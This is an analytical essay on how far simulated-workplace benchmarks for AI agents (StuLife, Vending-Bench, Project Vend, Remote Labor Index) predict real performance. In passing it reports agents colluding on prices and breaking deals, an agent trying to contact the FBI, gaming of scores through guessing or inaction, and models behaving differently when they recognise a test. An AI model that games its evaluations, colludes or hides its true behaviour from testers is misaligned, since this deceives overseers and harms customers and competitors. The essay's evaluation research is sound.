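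DeepSeek-R1 did better than Qwen3-30B in exams, lessons and everyday campus tasks, and had a higher retention rate and initiative score, yet its StuGPA is two points lower. Qwen3-30B may have attended more lessons without answering correctly, done better in the particular tasks that count towards daily life, or lost fewer responsibility points. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations, so it is unclear which ability, if any, Qwen3-30B's higher StuGPA reflects.

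GPT-5's first place on StuGPA is also fragile. It leads by 0.52 points, less than the value of two exam questions. If the questions were independent, the exam part of a score like GPT-5's would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Grok 4 completed more tasks than GPT-5 (15.23% to 12.35%) and had better exam results and a better retention rate.

### What one task is worth

The weights also determine which abilities StuGPA covers. The table shows the value of a single task, assuming every task within a part counts equally.

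| Task | Number listed | Points for each |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question | 160 | 0.31 |
| Advisor task | 72 | 0.11 |
| Class attended | 486 | 0.06 |
| Club task | 140 | 0.04 |
| Exploring the campus, choosing courses, planning the next semester or using the library | 427 | None directly |

One exam question adds about as much to an agent's StuGPA as seven club tasks. A third of StuLife's tasks earn no points, including all 200 that involve choosing courses, the most elaborate planning puzzles on the campus. Failing the course tasks doesn't lower the StuGPA either. Library tasks can only lower it, through the penalty for an unused seat.

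Punctuality counts more than the published weights suggest. An agent has to go to a classroom to take its midterms, which are worth 25 of the 50 exam points. In total, 55 of the 100 points depend on being in the right room at the right time. That weight may be reasonable, but it makes a low StuGPA mainly evidence about getting to class, and only secondarily about learning.

### Six points for breaking no promises

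The responsibility score starts at six and falls when the agent wastes a resource, for example by booking a library seat and not using it, or breaks a commitment, for example by missing a meeting it scheduled. An agent that never books or schedules anything loses no points in these ways.

Cai and colleagues don't give the size of the deductions, but suppose an agent loses half a point for each commitment it breaks. An agent that makes 20 commitments and keeps 18 would score 5 out of 6, while an agent that makes none would score 6. Most people would consider the first agent more responsible. Scoring the share of commitments kept, and giving no points to an agent that makes none, would correct this.

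Under the published rules, an agent can get a lower StuGPA by trying and failing than by doing nothing. An agent that did nothing all term would score 6, slightly above Llama-3.1-8B's 5.81. Llama-3.1-8B earned only 0.50 points outside the exams, so it must have lost at least 5.5 of its six responsibility points. It completed none of the everyday campus tasks, and it apparently lost points for breaking commitments it had made.

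A simple program could score much higher than 6. With four options per exam question, a program that guessed on the online finals and did nothing else would average 12.25 points, beating three of the 14 model configurations. If it also attended the midterms and guessed there, it would average 18.5, more than GPT-5. These totals assume that the program would lose no responsibility points for skipping everything else, as the published definition implies. Such a program would be a useful baseline because StuGPA has no natural zero. Guessing and inaction could produce a mark of about 17.90 out of 100, which might otherwise be taken for a small amount of ability.

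### Whether the exams test memory

In the standard test, no model reached the 25% that guessing would give on the exams. The highest score was Grok 4's 18.75%, or 30 questions out of 160. Of the versions of Qwen3-235B with added aids, only the one that combined memory, skills and planning passed 25%, with 25.63%. The simplest explanation for the low scores is that agents missed many of the midterms. An agent that doesn't reach the classroom gets zero for the exam, so it loses even the marks it could have got by guessing.

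The 14 configurations averaged 25.7 correct answers. If none of them took a midterm, they got about 32% of the final exam questions right, slightly above the guessing rate. If they took some midterms, their accuracy on the questions they saw was lower. Cai and colleagues report only the combined result for the two exams. Separate results would largely resolve the ambiguity.

The exams are also partly open-book, since the tools listed for both midterms and finals include the textbooks, the student handbook and the function for browsing them. Most of the questions still can't be answered from these alone, because they combine a textbook rule with an invented one that appears only in a lecture. In the Project Bluefin example, an agent could look up the data policy during the exam but would still need to have retained the rule about colours.

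Relying on the textbook alone can even lead an agent to the wrong answer, because the designers required each invented rule to change the answer that the textbook would give. An agent that looks up the policy and reasons perfectly from it will wrongly conclude that the Bluefin document is archivable. Similarly, when a programming lesson referred to an earlier class on the "Boolean Alchemy Spectral Protocol", the agent didn't recognise the protocol, assumed that it had no effect and applied ordinary logic. This was certain to produce a wrong answer, although a random guess would have had a one in four chance of being right. Some scores below the guessing rate may therefore come from sound reasoning with incomplete information.

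When an agent does remember the lectures, the exam format exaggerates how much it remembers. Each option combines a scenario with an outcome, and the four options in a question come from different lecture items. Suppose an agent can judge an option whenever it remembers the relevant rule, and otherwise guesses among those it can't rule out. If it remembers one of the four rules, it has a one in four chance that this rule identifies the correct option. Otherwise it eliminates one wrong option and guesses among the other three. Its chance of success is

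$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

More generally, if the agent remembers each rule independently with probability $q$, its expected accuracy is

$$q + \frac{1-q^4}{4}.$$

An agent that remembers a quarter of the rules would get 50% of the questions right, and one that remembers half would get 73%. Exam accuracy is useful for comparing agents that all take the exam, but it isn't the share of the course they retained.

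When Cai and colleagues gave models the relevant notes, GPT-5's exam accuracy rose from 16.88% to 97.50%, and Qwen3-8B's from 14.38% to 75.00%. This is the best evidence that missing information causes the low exam results. The questions are therefore well within the models' reasoning ability.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory, though, because it also removed the need to go to the midterms. An agent with a perfect memory that never went to a classroom would score at most 50%. If GPT-5 missed every midterm in the main test, the notes alone would have raised its score to about 49%, and the remaining 49 points of improvement would have come from not having to attend. If it took every midterm, the whole improvement would have come from the notes.

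Researchers could separate the two effects by testing each model under four conditions:

| | The agent must find its own way to exams | The harness takes it to every exam |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | The standard test | Shows the cost of missed exams |
| Notes supplied | Shows the cost of missing information | Similar to the experiment with notes |

### 1,284 tasks and 939 results

The published success rates are consistent with a total of 939 tasks, although the paper and the project's documentation both describe 1,284. GPT-5's results show this discrepancy.

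| Tasks | Number listed | GPT-5's success rate | Successes out of the number listed | Number that fits | Successes out of that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons | 486 | 7.78% | 37.8 | 334 | 26 |
| Everyday campus tasks | 638 | 14.16% | 90.3 | 445 | 63 |
| Exam questions | 160 | 16.88% | 27 | 160 | 27 |
| All | 1,284 | 12.35% | 158.6 | 939 | 116 |

With 486 lessons, the published rate of 7.78% would require 37.8 successes. Rounding doesn't explain the fraction, because 37 successes would be 7.61% and 38 would be 7.82%. With 334 lessons, 26 successes give the published rate. One percentage could match many totals by chance, but totals of 334, 445 and 160 fit all 14 configurations. In each configuration, the sum of the three success counts divided by 939 also gives the published overall rate.

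The calculation leaves 152 lessons and 193 everyday tasks unaccounted for, 345 tasks in all. Neither the paper nor ECNU-ICALK's documentation explains the difference. Cai and colleagues mark exactly 152 lessons as requiring long-term memory, so they may have left these out of the success rate and counted them only towards retention. But they mark 242 everyday tasks as requiring memory and 142 as requiring initiative, and neither number matches the missing 193. The list of tasks also contains a small error, since the six kinds of everyday task add up to 639, not 638.

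The agents seem to have attempted the 345 missing tasks, since GPT-5's average of 12.69 turns is consistent with all 1,284 tasks, while the smaller set would give 12.36. The researchers therefore probably left these tasks out when they calculated success, perhaps because some of them only give the agent information for later and have no outcome to check.

If every model had failed all the missing tasks, the ranking by success rate would stay the same, but the rates would change, with GPT-5's falling to 9.0%. If GPT-5 had succeeded at all of them, its rate would be 35.9%. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide enough that the success rate should be reported with the number of tasks it is based on. Researchers who submit results to the StuLife leaderboard have to send Cai and colleagues the output of their run in a file called `runs.json`. Publishing these files for the original models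 would let anyone count the graded tasks.

### The students in the human baseline

The students' StuGPA of 85.24 is the main evidence that StuLife is difficult for models in particular, rather than for anyone who attempts it. Cai and colleagues describe the participants as "several undergraduate and graduate students". They don't report how many students took part, what instructions they were given, how long they took, or whether each student completed the whole term or shared it with others.

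The most important omission concerns memory. The agents started each task with no record of the previous ones, but a person can't choose to forget a lecture. In one published excerpt, a student reads a long handout, notices an invented rule near the end that changes the numbering of a list, and decides to memorise it. The student later remembers the rule during a quiz and answers correctly. In the matching excerpt, the agent replies that it has no prior knowledge of the rule.

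Cai and colleagues attribute the agent's failure to poor judgement about which information is important. The agent may have that weakness, but this comparison can't show it, because unless the agent had saved the rule in the calendar, it would have lost the rule even if it had recognised its importance. The gap between 17.90 and 85.24 therefore combines differences in ability and test conditions.

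A fairer comparison would test people under the agents' conditions. Researchers could give each task to a different person, who would know only the task's text and whatever earlier participants had left in the calendar. A few lectures and the exams that depend on them, rather than all 1,284 tasks, would be enough to estimate how much memory contributes. Researchers have already tried the opposite, giving the agent a memory, with Qwen3-235B. The best version scored 21.07, so the available memory systems closed little of the gap, at least for that model.

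The students got 88.62% of lesson questions and 82.50% of exam questions right both in the experiment with supplied notes and in the main results, where nobody was supposed to have notes. If these were separate tests with the same underlying accuracy, both counts would match by chance only about once in 350 times. More likely, Cai and colleagues used one set of human results twice. If the students had the notes, they had information that the agents in the main comparison lacked. If they didn't, the comparison with notes understates how well people do with them.

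### When correct work fails

A *false failure* is acceptable work that a checking program marks as wrong. StuLife's email tasks are likely to produce false failures because the recipient, subject and body must all match the ground truth word for word. An agent that corrects a typing error or writes "Prof." instead of "Professor" fails the task, even if the email would satisfy any real recipient.

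One reason for strict matching is that the task gives the agent the exact text to send. In one run, the agent's first email to a professor failed because the command was badly formatted. The agent then sent a much shorter message that left out several required sentences. A loose check on the general meaning might have missed this failure to follow instructions. But success on such a task shows that the agent can copy text accurately into a tool, which is a small part of communicating well.

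Small copying errors add up within a task. A typical advisor task consists of an email, a room reservation and another email, so the agent has to get six email fields exactly right. If it has a 95% chance of copying each field perfectly, and the errors are independent, it gets all six right only 74% of the time. A misplaced word in a club application could also make the agent lose credit for dozens of later tasks that it performs correctly.

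The checker could compare the address exactly, ignore differences in spacing and punctuation, and test the body for the required facts. This looser check would be more likely to accept a message with a subtle mistake, so reporting both results would be safer than replacing one with the other. The difference would show how much of the failure rate comes from copying.

StuLife's checks can also reject a correct result because of how the agent reached it. According to ECNU-ICALK, the controller requires a logical sequence of actions for complex tasks, such as checking a room's availability before reserving it. This is sensible when the order affects the outcome. But an agent that successfully reserves the right room without checking first has saved a step. If that counted as a failure, the score would measure whether the agent followed a procedure rather than whether it could reserve a room.

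False failures of these kinds are unlikely to explain most of the gap between models and people. The students completed 91.13% of everyday tasks, so if the same program marked their work, its requirements could usually be met. Even if the program had wrongly rejected half of GPT-5's correct everyday work, GPT-5's true success rate on these tasks would be about 28%.

### When a shortcut passes

A *false success* is a pass that an agent achieves without the ability the task is meant to test. In StuLife, the simplest source of false successes is the multiple-choice format. A program that attended all 334 graded lessons and guessed would succeed at about 83 of them, more than three times GPT-5's 26. Lesson scores therefore depend heavily on attendance, and they are weak evidence of understanding when attendance is low.

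Most lessons don't test memory either. The lecturer's text explains the invented rule, describes a case and ends with the question, so the rule is still in the prompt when the agent answers. The agent needs memory only for lessons that review an earlier class. Success in an ordinary lesson shows that the agent got to class, read the text and perhaps looked up a rule in the textbook.

Cai and colleagues anticipated several shortcuts that an agent could take. For lessons on university regulations, a model first lists up to three specific details from the handbook, such as a fee, a deadline or the name of an office. The lecture must not mention these details, so the agent has to open the handbook to find them. The prompts also prohibit yes-or-no questions because they are easy to guess. But one of the examples in the prompts is a yes-or-no question about whether a student called Sarah is eligible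 for a course, and a model can follow a prompt's examples more closely than its rules.

An agent can also take a shortcut during course registration by following the roommate's advice instead of planning. Cai and colleagues plan more open-ended problems to discourage "leaderboard hacking". The invented rules work because no model has been trained on them, but the StuLife tasks are available online, and a later model trained on them could answer some exam questions without attending any lectures. Writing new rules for each round of testing would prevent this but make scores from different rounds harder to compare.

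### Checking the checker

An audit measures how often the marking is wrong, usually by having people review a sample of results. Let $t$ be the share of tasks the agent really completed, $f$ the share of those that the program wrongly fails, and $s$ the share of the others that it wrongly passes. The reported success rate is

$$r = t(1-f) + (1-t)s,$$

which gives

$$t = \frac{r-s}{1-f-s}.$$

Suppose a grading program wrongly fails 10% of good work and wrongly passes 5% of bad work. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks would score 81.5%, and one that completes 5% would score 9.25%, almost twice its true rate. When scores are as low as StuLife's, a small rate of false successes can matter more than a larger rate of false failures, because far more tasks are failed and could pass by mistake.

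Cai and colleagues don't report error rates for StuLife's marking. They used models and human reviewers to check the questions before the test. The experiment with supplied notes provides another check, in which GPT-5's answers differed from the answer key on only 9 of 494 questions. Cai and colleagues conclude from the high scores that the questions are well-defined and free from significant bias.

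The result supports the claim that models can solve the questions, but it is weaker evidence that the answers are correct. The designers had revised questions that a model couldn't answer consistently, so the finished set was likely to suit models. The students disagreed with the answer key on 66 of the 494 questions. Some of the students' answers were surely careless mistakes, but others may point to questions that models and people interpret differently. Independent reviewers could check for this with little effort by solving those 66 questions.

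The experiment also covers only lessons and exams, where the program just compares letters. The marking is more likely to go wrong in the everyday tasks, which require exact emails, set sequences and one correct reservation. The disagreements between $\tau$-bench's checking program and the people who played its customers are another reason to review individual cases.

A small audit can find serious faults but can't rule out moderate ones. GPT-5 failed 382 of the 445 graded everyday tasks. If reviewers checked 50 of these failures at random and found no false ones, the true rate of false failures could still be as high as 5.8%, at the 95% confidence level. That would be about 22 tasks, enough to raise GPT-5's success rate from 14% to 19%. This would roughly match Gemini 2.5 Pro's published rate of 18.88%, but comparing the two would require the same review of Gemini's failures.

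## From a simulated score to a claim about real deployment

Suppose an agent scores 70% in a simulated office, and a company wants to let it handle customer invoices. Even if the marking contains no errors, the score alone doesn't justify the decision. The company's reasoning depends on four premises:

1. The score measures the ability it is named after.
2. The simulated office resembles the company in the respects that matter for the work.
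3. The company will use the same model in the same harness.
4. The agent behaves the same way in the simulation as it does at work.

If all four premises are true, the company can expect roughly the same result with its own invoices. Construct validity concerns only the first premise. *External validity* is how well a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. It depends on where the company applies the result, since the same score may hold for a firm with clean records and patient customers but not for a firm with neither.

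### Seven differences from a real workplace

Huang and colleagues argue that benchmark scores are weak evidence of usefulness, partly because most tests have fixed rules and short, isolated tasks. A persistent world removes the isolation but often keeps the fixed rules and other simplifications.

| In many simulated worlds | In a real workplace | Effect on the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Records are complete and consistent | Records are missing, outdated or contradictory | Easier |
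| Rules stay the same | Rules change, and nobody has written some of them down | Easier |
| Each task has one correct answer | Several answers may be acceptable, or none | Easier to find a good option, harder to get credit for a different one |
| Tasks arrive one at a time | People interrupt | Easier |
| Mistakes harm nobody | Mistakes cost money and trust, so employers limit what an agent may do alone | Easier, because the agent needs fewer approvals |
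| Nobody tries to cheat the agent | Some people do | Easier |
| Nobody corrects the agent | Colleagues notice errors and fix them | Harder |

Some simulated worlds avoid several of these simplifications. TraineeBench interrupts its agents, and VibeLifeBench changes flights without notice and includes a fraudulent email.

Five of the seven differences make the simulation easier than real deployment, but its scores aren't necessarily too high overall. Human repair can outweigh several other differences, because an agent that rarely finishes a long job alone may usually finish it when a colleague catches most of its errors. Such a deployment still needs the colleague's time, so its success is weak evidence that the agent can work alone.

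A success rate also doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. Suppose two agents each process 1,000 invoices. One makes 50 mistakes that cost $10 each to correct, or $500 in total. The other makes 20 mistakes, but two of them each send $5,000 to the wrong supplier. The second agent has a higher success rate, 98% compared with 95%, but its mistakes cost about twenty times as much.

### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

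Vending machines offer a rare chance to compare a simulated business with a real one of the same kind. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) comes from the founders of Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. It gives each agent $500 and a simulated machine with 12 slots, and charges a daily fee of $2. The agent orders stock by email, and GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies using real information about each wholesaler.

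The simulation represents customers only through daily sales, so they never write or speak. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price sensitivity. A program uses these to calculate daily sales, adjusting for the weekday, season, weather and variety of products. With a price sensitivity of −2, for example, a price 10% above the reference would cut sales by about 20%.

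The score is the agent's final net worth, including unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs and o3-mini averaged $907. The one person who tried the task reached $844 in five hours. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst result was $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. In its shortest run, it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived and failed to stock the machine. It then decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 fee was still being charged.

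Andon Labs and Anthropic then opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office to see how the simulated results would carry over. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in 2025 and lost money. Its biggest loss came from selling metal cubes, which had become a craze among employees, for less than it had paid.

| What went wrong in the real shop | Could the original Vending-Bench have revealed it? |
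|---|---|
| Employees talked the agent into discounts and free items | No, because simulated customers can't talk to the agent |
| It passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online | No, because simulated customers make no special requests |
| It told customers to pay into an account that it had invented | No, because customers pay at the machine |
| It raised a price in response to high demand only once | Yes, because simulated sales respond to prices |
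| It believed in conversations and events that never happened | Yes, because agents had similar false beliefs about deliveries |

Most of the failures in the table therefore depended on customers who could talk. The shop was also only partly real. Andon Labs staff restocked it and played the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment. The shop differed from the simulation mainly in having real customers, although the model and the harness also differed.

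### Better tools and tired customers

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the following months, when Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 ran the shop. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic considers stricter procedures one of the most effective changes. The agent now had to research a new product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. It could also always see what it had paid for its stock.

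Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, and discounts fell by about 80%. But the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, tripled the number of refunds, and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the chief executive.

Because these changes overlapped, the profits don't show whether the model, the tools or the procedures mattered most. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which may explain part of the shop's improvement.

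People also had to intervene when the agents made mistakes. Both agents were ready to agree on a price for onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The shopkeeper offered another employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, based on an unchecked claim about votes. A simulated shop would have exposed the problem with the onion contract only if its designers had thought of that law, and nobody would have stepped in to cancel the contract.

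Anthropic then gave reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* a machine of their own. According to Futurism, its agents started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Profits from selling to colleagues therefore didn't reliably predict results even in another real office, where the customers were determined to get things for free.

Andon Labs used lessons from real shops to improve the simulation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists the additions in *Vending-Bench 2*, including dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The new version lasts a simulated year and scores the agent by its final bank balance. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in that year, but it calculated this figure rather than having a person attempt the task.

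### From vending machines to a café

In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk, Petersson (2026) said that Andon Labs' agents struggled at first to run real vending machines, but that the businesses became workable about six months later. The company eventually considered vending machines too easy and gave agents larger businesses, a café in Stockholm and a store in San Francisco.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the café for about two months, spent $15,000 with suppliers and took in $9,000. In the San Francisco store, an agent had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the agent had hired staff but made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. The agent predicted that the store would be profitable within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

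By June 22, the store's balance had fallen to $66,612, largely because of rent. The store had taken in $17,194 and spent $15,744 on running the models, which left $1,450 to cover stock, wages and rent. The original Vending-Bench doesn't deduct the cost of running the model, so an agent could make a simulated profit and still lose money for its owner.

Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the simpler the operation, the better the AI performs. A café involves baristas, contractors and city regulators, and its coffee maker has no programming interface. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that agents got better at running simulated and real vending machines over roughly the same period, without becoming good at running a café. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest balance in Petersson's results for the simulated year, but it took turns with two other models running the loss-making store, so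 the store's accounts don't show how well it would have done alone.

### Whether the tested agent is the one at work

Three models ran the San Francisco store in less than four months. A company that chooses an agent by its test score may also soon be using a different model, and a newer model isn't always better at the same job. Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Claude Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench 2. Petersson thinks this happened because Anthropic removed a part of the training meant to teach business skills, but presents no experiment that isolates the cause.

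The harness can make a test score too low or too high. The original Vending-Bench harness showed the model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, although the model could also save notes. An office with better record-keeping software might get more from the same model. The score may be too high if an agent that places orders freely in the simulation has to wait for approval at work. In Project Vend, the agent never had access to a payment system, so a person had to approve each purchase.

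Chen and colleagues consider how to divide credit between model and harness one of the main open problems in measuring long tasks. A company can avoid much of this problem by running the test itself with the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and budget it plans to use. It would have to repeat the test whenever one of these changed.

### Freelance projects

Another approach is to replace invented tasks with work that somebody has already paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) does this with projects in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The researchers collected 550 projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and kept 240 of them (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

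The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest scores, from July 2026, which predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

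| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% |

The best score is equivalent to 38 of the 240 projects. Claude Fable 5's first score was slightly higher, at 16.1%. According to The Decoder, this was because the evaluators had covered only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model.

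The sixfold rise from 2.5% reflects better harnesses as well as better models. The spending limit per project rose from $30 in 2025 to $50 in 2026, or $150 for Claude Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. In 2026, each project could also run for up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision, which improved the results. The Center for AI Safety chose this setup partly to match how people use these models at work. The new scores are therefore probably a better guide to deployment than the old ones, but they are less useful for measuring how much the models alone have improved.

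The Remote Labor Index still isn't a deployment. It leaves out projects that require physical work, direct contact with clients or a long wait for results. The agent hands in its work once, whereas a freelancer can usually ask what the client meant and make changes afterwards. This lack of feedback makes the test harder than freelancing, although the lack of interruptions makes it easier.

It also tests different abilities from a simulated campus. When Scale Labs reviewed failed projects, 46% contained poor-quality work, such as childlike drawings, and 36% were incomplete. An agent could remember every meeting and answer every email correctly but be unable to design a ring. A low automation rate is therefore not evidence that high scores in a simulated office are wrong.

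The automation rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the professional's working time increased, so longer tasks were not generally harder for agents. Some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, remained out of reach. These results count against the common extrapolation from the length of the simulated tasks an agent can complete to the real jobs it can do.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

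In the October 2026 round of its test, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and the models had to find the relevant background and use the necessary tools themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, held the models to the standards they expect of people's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each averaging 65% of the available marks.

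*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported another round in November. None of the six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

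Partial credit can be a very misleading forecast of labour saved, as an average of 82% with no task up to standard shows. If an article has sound data but misses the main finding, somebody still has to read all of it, notice the omission and rewrite it. The labour saved also depends on the required standard, since an employer may accept work from a contractor that they would reject from an employee.

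| | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | 240 finished projects from many freelancers | 11 tasks from one research group in the October round |
| Selection | Excludes contact with clients, physical work and long-term results | Covers the kinds of work that Epoch does regularly |
| Standard | A reasonable client would accept the work | The work meets the standard for an employee |
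| Best result | 15.8% of projects accepted | 82% of marks on average, with no task up to standard |

The 15.8% and the 82% aren't comparable, because the first is the share of projects accepted and the second includes partial credit. The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work than Epoch's test. Epoch's test includes more of the context around a task, but its results may not hold for other employers.

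Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores diverge from performance at real work. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty by what earlier models could do, they favour tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models for the test. The preference for easy marking particularly affects simulated offices, where a program usually has to check the result. A program can check whether an agent booked the right room much more easily than whether it identified the most important finding in a report it wrote.

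### Do better simulated scores go with better real results?

The most direct way to test whether simulated scores predict real performance would be to run the same agents in a simulated business and a real one and calculate the correlation between their results. Anthropic's reports on Project Vend don't include such a calculation. Each version of the shop differed from the last in several ways, and no group of models ran comparable shops side by side.

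Such a study would need more than a few models. If simulated and real performance were unrelated, the two rankings would still match exactly one time in six for three models, compared with one time in 720 for six models. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports six models, seven real vending machines, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Six models would be enough, but their real results would be comparable only if they ran similar machines with similar customers for similar periods.

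Comparing different tests gives weaker evidence, but it shows that rankings can reverse. GPT-5.5 finished above both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Petersson's Vending-Bench 2 results but below both in the Remote Labor Index. The two tests use different harnesses and require different skills, so both rankings may be correct. But a company that wants an agent for design work would learn little from how well it sells snacks in Vending-Bench 2.

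Even a strong correlation between simulated and real scores might not be enough to predict how much work an agent can do. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and compared its verdicts with those of human evaluators. The two ranked models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. A simulated office could likewise help a company choose the better of two agents but greatly overstate how much work either could do.

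*MiniCorp* validates the simulated world instead of the agents' scores. Zeng and colleagues check whether the market responds to a business decision in the right direction and at the right speed, whether the gains and losses fall on the right participants, and whether improving one result worsens another as it does in real markets. They test the market as a whole because individually realistic advertising, pricing and ranking systems can interact unrealistically. Passing these checks is evidence that the simulation resembles a real business, but it doesn't show that an agent that succeeds there would succeed with real customers.

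Another weakness of comparing final results, according to *AutoVend* (2026), is that they reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent might make the same profit in a simulation and a real shop, but because of good pricing in the simulation and a generous customer in the shop. *AutoVend* therefore links performance to individual sites and the work done there. Researchers could compare each of these measures, such as how often each machine runs out of stock, with a real operator's records.

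### The case for simulation

The café shows that researchers lose control over conditions when they leave the simulation. Its results improved modestly after GPT-5.5 took over from Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini had been in charge during the opening, when newspaper coverage brought unusual attention and demand, so the two models faced different conditions. Repeated simulated runs that gave both models the same start and customers would have *internal validity*, meaning that they correctly identify the cause of a difference within the experiment, even if the difference doesn't carry over to a real café.

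A week at the café also couldn't be replayed with a different decision, as a week in MiniCorp can. When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, it replied that the hours were ideal because there were no sales outside them. The café had never been open at other times, so its records contained no evidence about them. To find out, the café would have to try longer hours and wait, and any change in sales might still be due to the weather or the season.

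Rare events are another reason to simulate. One of Andon Labs' radio stations, run by Gemini, played a Nazi-era marching song at a listener's request. This showed that the mistake was possible but not how likely it was, which Petersson calls the "N=1 problem". To estimate how likely it was, Andon Labs copied the station's history up to the request and simulated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of its runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

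If the trials are independent, a model that refuses to play the song in all 25 could still have a true rate of playing it of up to about 11%, at the 95% confidence level. But no real station could have sent the same request 100 times under the same conditions, and listeners would have heard each failure. Starting from a real history also makes the simulation more realistic, although a model may still recognise that it is being tested, which would undermine the assumption that it behaves the same way at work.

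Andon Labs can use copies like this to try requests that would be reckless in a real business. In a demonstration, Petersson told the agents in a copied store to delete everything on their computer, and they refused.

### Why passing and failing mean different things

A fail is usually more informative than a pass when the simulation is easier than the real job, and a pass is usually more informative when the simulation is harder. As a made-up example, suppose 40 of 100 agents could do a certain real job. In an easier simulation, all 40 pass, but so do 30 of the other 60. In a harder one, only 20 of the capable agents pass, and none of the others do.

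| | Agents that pass | Share of these that could do the job | Agents that fail | Share of these that could do the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier simulation | 70 | 57% | 30 | 0% |
| Harder simulation | 20 | 100% | 80 | 25% |

Failing the easier simulation is strong evidence against an agent, and passing the harder one is strong evidence in its favour. Passing the easier one or failing the harder one is only weak evidence.

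Most simulated offices are easier than real ones in some respects and harder in others, so researchers have to examine why an agent passed or failed. If an agent forgets which goods it has ordered, it will probably have trouble in a real shop too, unless a person is keeping track. If it fails because it wrote "Prof." instead of "Professor", the failure is almost no evidence of how it would do at work. An agent that runs a simulated vending machine profitably has shown that it can order, price and restock for months, but not that it can refuse a discount to a persistent customer.

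Success can even depend on conduct that a real company would have to forbid. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) describes a simulated year in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. The models began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below a minimum price it had proposed. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure doesn't show how much of the money came from coordinated prices, and a real business could face prosecution for fixing prices with its competitors.

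## Whether agents behave differently when they recognise a test

A simulated office can predict how an agent will behave in a real one only if the agent behaves the same way in both. It might not, because models can often recognise a test, an ability that researchers call *evaluation awareness*. An agent that suspects its office is simulated may behave better than usual because it expects a grade, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

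### Three claims about awareness

The claim that a model knows it is being tested may mean that it can tell tests from real use when asked, that it considers unprompted whether it is being tested, or that it behaves differently as a result, and each of these needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can tell tests from real use when asked | Its answers about records of both | Whether it would think of the question by itself |
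| The model considers the question unprompted | Its reasoning or internal activity during a task that doesn't raise the question | Whether the thought affects what it does |
| Its behaviour changes as a result | A comparison in which only the model's belief differs | Whether the change would be the same in another setting |

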